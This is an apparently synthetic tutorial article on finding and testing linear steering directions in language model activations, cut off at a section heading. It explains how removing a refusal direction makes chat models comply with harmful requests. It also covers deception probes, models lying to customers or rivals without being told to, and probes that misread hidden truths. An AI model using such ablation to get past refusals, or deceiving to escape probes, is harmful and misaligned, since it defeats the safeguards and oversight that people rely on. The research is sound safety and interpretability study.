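# Linear directions in language model activations that switch behaviour

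## What is a direction in a model's activations, and when does it act as a switch?

A language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes long lists of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in such a list, in which some entries go up and others go down, always in the same proportions. Researchers can shift a list along a direction while the model runs and see how the output changes. The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found, in each of 13 open chat models, a direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. One model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga can be dangerous.

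The choice between correcting an answer and leaving it alone may work in a similar way. After writing "1 + 1 = 3", a model can end its reply or continue with "Wait, that is wrong, the answer is 2." *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested almost exactly this case. When Tsui put the sentence "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply, the model stopped there. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model pointed out the mistake and gave the right sum. The model could do the arithmetic, so it makes sense to look for the cause of the difference in its activations.

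### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "3" can come to reflect the "1 + 1" before it. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

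vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds remains available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which the parts of a model communicate across layers and token positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the example, the token that ends the reply competes with tokens such as "Wait", and whatever changes their relative probabilities has to pass through the residual stream.

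An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, so the "3" has a separate activation at every layer. An activation has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nothing about the architecture implies that one entry should record "error" and another "arithmetic". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual entries are an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers therefore look at directions, most of which involve many entries at once.

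### Measuring an activation along a direction

The measurement is a dot product: multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry, and add up the results. Take three entries in place of thousands. Let the activation at "3" be (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation's value on the direction is then

2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

Geometrically, 3.6 is how far the point lies along the line, and a negative value would put it on the other side of the origin. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses this signed projection to follow a model's choices in lottery and bargaining games. Some researchers also divide by the activation's length, which gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and keeps unusually long activations from dominating an average.

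Steering changes the value by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation. Adding twice the direction raises the value by 2, from 3.6 to 5.6, and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. Researchers usually find the direction by subtracting the average activation of one group of runs from that of another, or by training a simple classifier to tell the groups apart.

An activation has a value along any direction, even one chosen at random, so that value is informative only if the model's computation uses the direction to represent something.

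### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning comes from word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported regularities in the vectors that neural networks learn for words. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The step from a male word to its female counterpart seemed to be roughly the same vector whichever word one started from. The results were less reliable than their fame suggests. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

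Those early systems also gave each word a single vector regardless of context, so "bad" had the same vector in "not too bad, actually" as anywhere else. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute a new vector for each token based on its context, and that vector can reflect properties of a whole statement, such as whether it is true. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces the work from word vectors to 2023, when Turner and colleagues and Zou and colleagues began to control the output of language models by changing their activations during a run. Turner's group called this activation engineering, and Zou's group called it representation engineering. By then, the underlying assumption was known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

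The hypothesis has two parts, which Chris Olah separated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Under "composition as addition", a model represents several concepts together by adding their directions. Under "intensity as scaling", a longer component along a direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present. As a formula, with d₁, d₂ and so on for the directions and x₁, x₂ for the strengths:

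activation = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the additive part in its simplest form, in which the activation is the sum of its concepts' vectors. In the example, the activation at "3" might be the sum of directions for digits, arithmetic, text in the model's own reply, and error. If a concept's intensity scales its vector, a blatant mistake like this one should have a longer error component than a slip in a long multiplication that the model detects only weakly.

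The strength x₁ can be read back out by taking the dot product of the activation with d₁. The result is x₁ plus a contribution from every other direction that is not perpendicular to d₁, so it is accurate only if those contributions are small. This condition is easier to meet in a space of thousands of dimensions, where even random directions are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. Researchers call this superposition.

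Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that a network represents some concepts as directions, from a strong form, that it represents all of them this way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. There are counterexamples to the strong form. For instance, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Hardly anything could refute the weak form. As Lee and colleagues observe, success with one concept in one model does not guarantee success with another concept or model.

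A failed search for a direction can be just as hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could distinguish black discs from white ones in the network's activations with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers used the categories "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did encode the discs linearly, but by owner rather than colour. Similarly, a search for a "false statement" direction might fail in a model that sorts statements by who made them.

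Research on switches needs only the weak form, and needs it to hold only for one direction and one behaviour in one model. Even then, the part about scaling should be treated with caution, because Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths.

### What makes a direction a switch

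A direction is a behavioural switch if changing the activations' value along it moves the model from one of two behaviours to the other. In the example, the behaviours are "end the reply" and "correct the sum". The change in value must cause the change in behaviour, so a direction does not qualify merely because its values differ between the two kinds of run. For example, *ChainSearch* (2026) examined models on an arithmetic task in which the written reasoning can backtrack. A linear readout could tell correct reasoning from incorrect, but steering along the readout's directions brought no consistent improvement.

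The definition also doesn't specify what the direction represents. When a model has written "1 + 1 = 3" and is about to correct it, the direction could represent at least three things: the error in the text, which is a property of the input and is there whatever the model does next; a state that amounts to doubting the answer, which the model may be in; or the action of correcting it. In most runs these occur together, so comparing runs that end in correction with runs that don't will tend to pick up a mixture of all three.

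*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* shows that a model's assessment of harm can be separated from its refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared harmful requests that the model accepted with harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The team then steered the model on harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same steering makes a model refuse when it receives the request without the question. A similar test for the arithmetic example would be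 to ask the model whether the sum is right. If steering makes the model correct "1 + 1 = 3" but doesn't change its answer to that question, it probably acts on the correction and not on any assessment of the sum.

The distinction between an error and the model's internal state matters just as much when models correct themselves. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that the models could recognise as wrong when questioned separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give her real birthplace when asked for it directly. Yang and Jia trained a linear classifier on unrelated true and false answers, then applied it just after the model had given its own answer. The classifier's score was poor at predicting whether the answer was right, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract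 it. They call what the score measures the model's momentary belief. When they pushed activations towards disbelief, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, counting both right and wrong ones. Pushing activations towards belief reduced retractions to nearly zero.

A direction that represents a state can therefore act as a switch for an action, and the state need not concern any particular statement. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had a model play a guessing game with a hidden rule, and subtracted its activations before it satisfied the rule from its activations afterwards. The resulting direction appears to track whether the current attempt is going well. On competition mathematics problems, the activation along this direction falls sharply just before the model backtracks, and artificially raising it makes backtracking rarer. A direction that represents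 a property of the input can also act as a switch. The direction that Tsui found to govern self-correction reflects whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's.

The uses of a direction depend on what it tracks. A direction that tracks errors in the text could help a monitor flag "1 + 1 = 3" even when the model doesn't comment on it. The monitor would miss that case if the direction instead tracked the act of correcting, and pushing the activations along that direction might well make the model retract "1 + 1 = 2".

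### Why the word "switch" can mislead

A light switch has two positions. An activation's value on a direction can be any number, and the behaviour need not jump when the number changes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer the clearest account of the relation. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a behaviour and the probability of its opposite. If p is the probability and m the strength of the push, their model says

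log(p / (1 − p)) = b + a × m

where b is the starting point that the prompt sets, and a is how strongly the direction acts. The log-odds move in a straight line, but the probability follows an S-curve. Suppose the log-odds of correcting "1 + 1 = 3" start at −4 and rise by 2 with each unit of push. The probability of a correction then goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Most of the change falls in the middle two steps, and an observer who tried only the end points would see a switch.

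Bigelow and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about personality, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. On data not used for fitting, the predicted probabilities had a 0.98 correlation with the model's actual probabilities. Examples of the target personality in the prompt also added to the log-odds, so a push too weak to change the model's answer after one prompt could change it after another. The relationship was linear only for moderate pushes, and steering had no clear effect in at least one other model.

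Some of the suddenness comes from how researchers generate text. Tsui ran the models at temperature zero, so they always produced the most probable token. If only two continuations compete, a rise from 49% to 51% in one's probability changes the output, even though the activation has barely changed. Because prompts differ in how far they are from this threshold, the share of corrected answers across many prompts rises gradually. An average can also hide failures on individual inputs. Braun notes that steering vectors that work on the whole often have no effect on particular inputs, or push them towards the opposite behaviour.

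The S-curve is not universal either. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted curves to the effect of increasing steering strength and rejected a simple proportional response. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of one model and found three patterns. Autonomy and deference grew steadily with steering strength until the output abruptly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths, then settled into a qualitatively different behaviour at high ones. For persistence and attitude to risk, stronger steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user without replacing it with another action. Those last two directions are not switches by the definition above. In the arithmetic example, the equivalent would be a push that keeps the model writing after "1 + 1 = 3" but doesn't produce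 a correction.

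## How do researchers find the direction for a behaviour?

Researchers usually subtract the average activation of runs without the behaviour from that of runs with it. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions this way, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The subtraction is easy, but it is hard to decide which inputs to compare, which token and layer to read activations from, and which of the resulting directions to keep.

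### Building contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two inputs or runs that differ, as far as possible, only in the behaviour or property under study. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels what the two have in common and leaves a direction that includes any unintended differences between them.

Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from four collections of dangerous prompts and their harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups differed in topic and style as well as harmfulness. Other researchers match their pairs more closely. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses each multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other answer. Tsui's pairs contain the same wrong sum, "1 + 1 = 3", and differ only in the marker that assigns it to the user or to the model.

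Longer reasoning needs a different approach. *Finding an error detection feature in DeepSeek R1*, a write-up of a weekend project on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, started from the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. Its author cut each solution off about halfway and made a copy with the last number changed. Of about 49,000 pairs, the author kept about 21,000 in which the change made words such as "Wait" and "But" much more likely to come next.

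Researchers can also keep the answer fixed and vary the instruction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement, so the activations came from fragments such as "The blue whale is the…", which are not yet true or false.

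The last option is to let the model choose how to behave and sort the runs afterwards. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, wrote 48 scenarios in which a model had a reason to hide something, such as a defect in a product it was selling. Another model graded about 6,900 of the answers, and Glover compared the deceptive ones with the honest ones. This method captures behaviour that the model produces without being told to, but it gives the researcher less control over other differences between the answers, such as length.

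### Choosing the token and the layer

An activation can reflect only the text up to its own token, so the choice of token determines what the direction can contain.

At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the request but generated nothing, so differences in activations there reflect the request and the model's preparation for answering it. Arditi and colleagues used the formatting tokens after the request for this reason. Tsui took activations at the token that completes an error, which is the first place where the model could detect the error. Glover averaged activations over the whole answer, which captures the behaviour as it happens and evens out the effects of individual words.

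A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which tokens' activations it reads. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B incentives to deceive without telling it to, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to recognise the deceptive runs. The probe was right 53% of the time at the last token of the prompt, little better than guessing, and 93% of the time over the tokens of the answer. Yet directions from the last prompt token were better for steering, so the tokens where a probe is most accurate may not provide the best direction for changing the behaviour.

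In long reasoning, the right label can change from one token to the next. The model in *ChainSearch* combines numbers to reach a target, and one bad step can make the target unreachable until the model backtracks. Nwadike and colleagues therefore labelled each step by whether the target was still reachable. They also trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be right. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random attempt that ends in a right answer above a random one that ends in a wrong answer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was above chance early in the reasoning and reached about 0.94 by the end.

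There is no standard layer either. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the signal of a wrong solution was strongest 70–85% of the way through the model. The DeepSeek write-up used activation patching to choose layer 20. This method replaces an activation in one run with its value from the paired run, and doing so at layer 20 reproduced most of the change in the next word. Tsui chose layer 13 after tuning.

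Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of these choices to measure how much each one matters. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. They tried only three layers, and most of their token options were within the answer, so Luikham's result doesn't contradict theirs. But a researcher with limited time should probably spend most of it on the contrast pairs.

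### Computing the difference

The direction is the difference between two averages:

d = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

Researchers often divide d by its length, as *Selective Steering* (2026) does at each layer, to get a unit direction. An example with three entries shows the whole calculation. Suppose a model has written "1 + 1 = 3" in many different runs. In the runs where it goes on to correct the sum, the activations average (3, 4, 1). In the runs where it leaves the error, they average (0, 0, 1). Then

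difference = (3, 4, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 0)

length = √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5

unit direction = (3, 4, 0) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The average correcting run has a value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on this direction, and the average leaving run has a value of 0. The midpoint, 2.5, can serve as a threshold. Now take a new run with the activation (2, 1, 5). Its value is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0

This is below 2.5, so the prediction is "leave". The third entry is the largest of the three but has no effect, because the two groups have the same average there.

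Researchers can't tell from the averages alone how much the groups overlap. If the values in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold misclassifies fewer than 1% of runs. With a standard deviation of 5, it misclassifies 31%. *Sweep Less, Steer More* measures the separation with d′, an index Braun proposed for steering that divides the distance between the averages by the spread around them. In the first case d′ is 5, and in the second it is 1. Researchers can calculate d′ from the recorded activations, so they can compare layers before they steer anything.

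### Selecting one direction

Each combination of token and layer gives a candidate direction, so five tokens and 32 layers give 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests that they had not used to compute it. They chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

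Selecting a refusal direction requires an automatic way to recognise a refusal. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reports that the selection step relied on the probability of opening tokens such as "I" and "As". That rule counts "I can do that!" as a refusal and misses "Here's why I cannot help". A search for a correction direction would have the same problem if it looked only for "Wait".

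COSMIC avoids the problem by comparing activations. It starts from the same kind of candidates and gives each one a score:

score = cos(harmless with the direction added, harmful) + cos(harmful with the direction removed, harmless)

Each term is the cosine between two average activations. The score is high if adding the direction makes the activations for harmless requests resemble those for harmful ones, and removing it makes the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. Siu and colleagues calculate the score only at the 10% of layers where the two kinds of request differ most. They also exclude candidates that disturb the model's answers to harmless requests too much. In tests on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, COSMIC generally performed about as well as selection by output text, and it can also work when a model refuses in unusual words. However, it relies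 on the assumption that a model will refuse a request if its activations resemble those for harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues show that harmfulness and refusal do not always occur together.

### Probes, components, latents and projections

A difference in means ignores how much each entry varies within a group. Logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe, takes this into account. It calculates

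probability of "correct" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

for an activation x, and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The weights then serve as the direction. Suppose that in the example above the second entry fluctuates wildly from run to run while the first is steady. The difference in means still gives the second entry the larger weight, 0.8. Logistic regression relies mostly on the first. That makes for better predictions, but steering along w would then leave out most of the change in the second entry that accompanies a correction.

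For detecting a behaviour, training a classifier often works little better than taking a difference in means. Glover found that a difference in means did as well as logistic regression and a small neural network on the same activations. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on Google's Gemma-2 models and found that differences in means detected concepts best. More complex classifiers may not help either. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a linear probe detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.944 for a small neural network, and 20 training problems were enough to reach that level.

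Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without needing labels. In the example, if the third entry recorded the problem's length and varied more than anything else, the first principal component would be close to (0, 0, 1), which is useless for predicting corrections. Researchers can reduce this risk by analysing the differences within contrast pairs, because a property that both members share cancels out.

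A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents. Researchers then search the dictionary for a latent that is more active when the behaviour occurs. This can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label, but training doesn't guarantee a latent for any particular behaviour. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, SAEs did worse than simple baselines.

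Iterative nullspace projection is a method for finding every direction that carries a property. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until the probes do no better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, and *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) classes it as concept erasure. It is better suited to deleting information than to finding a direction that switches behaviour, because a probe can detect a trace of the property that the model never uses.

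### Do trained vectors steer better?

All of these methods start from recorded activations. A researcher can instead freeze the model, add a vector to its activations, and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model produces the desired text. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained refusal directions to meet three goals at once:

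- With the direction removed, the model answers harmful requests.
- With the direction added, it refuses harmless ones.
- With the direction removed, its answers to harmless requests stay the same.

The third goal matters because removing a difference-in-means direction for refusal tends to lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Removing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the trained direction. The two methods are not fully independent, because Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference in means to generate the answers and refusals they trained on.

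Some methods train a vector on preferences between responses. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes one such method, *RePS*, which trains a single vector to bring out a concept when added and suppress it when removed.

Hewitt argues that trained vectors steer better and do less damage to the quality of the text. Hewitt's example of one vector that steers towards four different tasks came from such training, so a critic could object that the vector is artificial and reveals little about how the model normally works. In a 2026 essay, Africa defends differences in means as natural, roughly in the sense that they reflect how the model normally works. Hewitt sees no reason to accept this, because an average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and artificial vectors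 to define it formally.

The evidence on performance mostly favours Hewitt, but there are exceptions. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike and colleagues compared answers to 256 test problems with and without steering. A vector trained to make right answers more likely corrected 5 wrong answers and made 3 right answers wrong. The difference in means corrected 5 and made 4 wrong. Neither result is distinguishable from no effect. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) grants that trained vectors can give strong control, but they take more work to train, have more settings to tune and are harder to interpret.

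The two sides of the disagreement about naturalness may be answering different questions. A difference in means describes something that did vary between ordinary runs, but the model may not use it. Successful training ensures that a trained vector affects the output, though the vector may be unlike anything the model produces unaided. Researchers could test this by measuring ordinary activations along the trained vector. If the values don't differ between runs with and without the behaviour, the vector may be a good tool for control but is a poor explanation of what the model does.

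Different methods can also find different directions for the same behaviour. *ChainSearch* compared the trained vectors with the plane that contains both the probe's direction and the difference in means. In the residual stream, the trained vectors were barely closer to that plane than random vectors would be.

### How a contrast set can teach the wrong thing

If the answer that shows the behaviour is always "(A)" in a set of multiple-choice questions, the difference in means will include a direction for writing "A". Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that accidental biases can account for a substantial part of a vector's effect. Shuffling the answer letters removes the bias towards "A", but other confounds are harder to remove.

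Research on deception has the best-documented one. The easiest way to collect lies is to tell a model to lie, but a direction from such runs may represent obedience to that instruction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how well the two labels match. If half the runs have an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, then "the instruction was to deceive" agrees with "the model lied" in this share of runs:

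agreement = ½ × [(1 − share of lies under the honest instruction) + share of lies under the deceptive instruction]

If a model lies in 5% of runs under the honest instruction and 90% of runs under the deceptive one, a probe that detected only the instruction would be 92.5% accurate at detecting lies, given equal numbers of runs. Jayabahu also inserted answers that stated nothing true or false, and probes could still distinguish the instructions.

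Instructed lies may also differ in kind from uninstructed ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 9% of cases when it only had an incentive and in 88% when told to. Across models, uninstructed lies also involved less omission and coercion. However, the instructed version also gave the models a deceptive role and worked examples, so these differences may not be due to the instruction alone.

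Luikham compared the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception. Over the tokens of the answer, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.5, where random directions would have about 0.01. A probe trained on instructed deception recognised uninstructed deception with 89% accuracy, compared with 93% for a probe trained on uninstructed examples. But when the probes had to identify the type of deception, the one trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications. So a direction found from instructed lies contains something about deception in general, but also much that is specific to the instruction.

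Glover's scenarios avoid the problem by never telling the model to lie. Glover also tested two other explanations. A probe given only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.58–0.68, compared with 0.84–0.97 for the deception direction. A probe on the last token of the prompt performed close to chance, so the direction was not just detecting prompts that encourage deception.

Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't protect against a confound that the held-out data share. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either. With a Gemma-2-9B model that always gave rivals the false bit, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for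 the true bit in conversations with rivals. It ranked almost every case backwards, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had hidden the truth from the probe. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had more training data, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the result shows only that the activations still contained the true bit. In another test, two probes that were both perfect on held-out conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on conversations with rivals.

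Work on errors faces a similar problem. The DeepSeek write-up replaced a number in finished reasoning with an arbitrary one. This creates an error, but it also creates text that the model would have been unlikely to write, and the direction could represent that unlikeliness. Unexpected but correct numbers would make a useful control. The author also kept only the pairs in which the change made the model much more likely to object, so the error and the tendency to correct it always occurred together in the data. The author acknowledged that the edits were crude and then examined mistakes that the model had made by itself.

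Researchers can separate some of these properties by choosing which runs to compare. If every run contains "1 + 1 = 3", as in the worked example, the error is present in both groups and cancels out. The direction can then represent the decision to correct, but it can also represent how strongly the model represents the sum as wrong, since that signal may be stronger in the runs where it makes a correction. If researchers instead compare uncorrected errors with correct sums that the model leaves alone, neither group contains a correction, so any remaining direction has to come from the error or from the model's response to it.

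## How do they test whether the model uses the direction?

A direction can separate two groups of runs perfectly and still play no part in what the model does. When researchers say that a direction is behind a behaviour, they may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others:

- The behaviour is readable from the direction, meaning that an activation's value on it predicts what the model will do. Researchers test this on runs that they did not use to find the direction.
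- The direction gives control over the behaviour. To test this, they push activations along it and see whether the behaviour changes.
- The model relies on the direction in ordinary runs, when nobody interferes. Here they remove the direction, or swap in its value from another run, and measure how much of the behaviour goes away.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested all three claims on one behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B and found support for each. The model sometimes replies with a clarifying question to mildly uncomfortable requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It did so for 42 of 100 prompts, and a linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether it would with a balanced accuracy of 87%, where guessing gives 50%. Without steering, the model asked a clarifying question on 40% of the test prompts. Pushing activations along the difference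 in means raised that to 86%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to zero. Removing the direction reduced the clarifying questions but did not eliminate them. They fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing.

### Scoring predictions with AUROC

Accuracy depends on where the researcher puts the threshold. AUROC avoids that choice by comparing runs in pairs. Suppose three runs that correct "1 + 1 = 3" have values of 6, 5 and 2 on a direction, and three runs that leave the error have values of 3, 0 and −1. Pairing each run that corrects the error with each run that leaves it gives nine pairs. The correcting run has the higher value in every pair except 2 against 3, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half.

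A high AUROC doesn't show what information the probe uses. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. Jalal-Kamali instead trained an identical probe on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had not written any of the responses. That probe still reached 72%, because the prompts that led to clarifying questions were already more ambiguous. The large model's probe scored about 15 points higher, which may reflect the model's preparation for its response or just a more detailed representation of the prompt.

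### Adding, removing and replacing a value

In the previous section's worked example, the difference vector was (3, 4, 0), the unit direction d was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the midpoint between the two groups was 2.5. A new run with the activation (2, 1, 5) had a value of 2.0 along d, below the midpoint, so the prediction was that the model would leave the error.

The simplest intervention is addition:

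new activation = activation + α × difference vector

With a steering coefficient α of 0.5, this gives

(2, 1, 5) + 0.5 × (3, 4, 0) = (3.5, 3, 5)

The value rises from 2.0 to 4.5, past the midpoint. If the direction controls whether the model corrects the sum, the model should now be more likely to correct it.

Ablation removes the component along the direction:

new activation = activation − (activation · d) × d

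(2, 1, 5) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5)

The new value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vectors at a single layer, but ablated them at every layer and every token. The wider scope matters because later layers can add the component back. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) compared the two scopes on 100 prompts with the same refusal direction. Setting its value to zero at one layer and one token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while ablating it everywhere lowered it by 45 points.

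Clamping sets the value to a chosen target:

new activation = activation + (target − current value) × d

For a target of 5, the activation becomes (2, 1, 5) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 5). Clamping gives every run the same value along the direction, whereas addition shifts every run by the same amount, which preserves the differences between runs.

Component patching uses the same formula but takes the target value from a matched run. Suppose the model corrects the error in the matched run, where its activation is (4, 2, 0) and its value along the direction is 4.0. Ordinary activation patching would replace (2, 1, 5) with (4, 2, 0). Component patching changes only the value along the direction, which produces (3.2, 2.6, 5). If the full patch causes a correction and the component patch doesn't, the direction did not carry the difference responsible for the correction.

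Che and Li found that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was 11.2 percentage points more accurate when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". One SAE latent was more active for familiar names, so they tested whether it caused the gain. Copying only the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered none of the gain, whereas copying the whole activation recovered 10.6 points.

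### When zero is the wrong baseline

Ablation treats a value of zero as the absence of the behaviour. This holds in the worked example because the runs that leave the error average zero. If the leaving runs instead averaged (3, 4, 1) and the correcting runs (6, 8, 1), the difference would still be (3, 4, 0) and the direction would be unchanged, but the average values along it would be 5 and 10. Ablation would set both to zero, which is as far below the leaving average as the correcting average is above it. The model may never produce such values without intervention, so its behaviour there is hard to predict. Setting the value to 5 instead would give the correcting runs the same value as the average leaving run, which would itself be unchanged.

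Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, built this correction into a method called affine concept editing. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is the value of the group without the behaviour:

new activation = activation − (activation · d) × d + (average without the behaviour · d) × d + α × difference vector

For the activation (2, 1, 5), the first two terms give (0.8, −0.6, 5), as before. The third adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives (3.8, 3.4, 5). So α = 0 puts the value at 5, the level of the leaving runs, and α = 1 puts it at 10, the level of the correcting runs.

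Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on refusal in ten open models. With plain addition, the result depended on the prompt. At α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, Llama 3 8B gave career advice but refused to help create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. With the affine edit, it answered both requests at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. The benefit was most obvious in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ablation made that model produce strings of digits and symbols, and the affine edit restored coherent text.

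Control was still imperfect. Llama 3 8B responded most consistently at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, outside the range the theory predicts, and some models did not respond well to any method. Marshall and colleagues also chose the layer by looking at the steering results, which may make the method look better than it is. Later work still supports their central point. *Centered Ablation* (2026) found that ablation at the last layer can either have too little effect or make the output collapse, and it derived another correction from how ablation changes the probabilities of output words. The direction that best separated the groups was also the least effective to ablate.

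### Controls and the errors they catch

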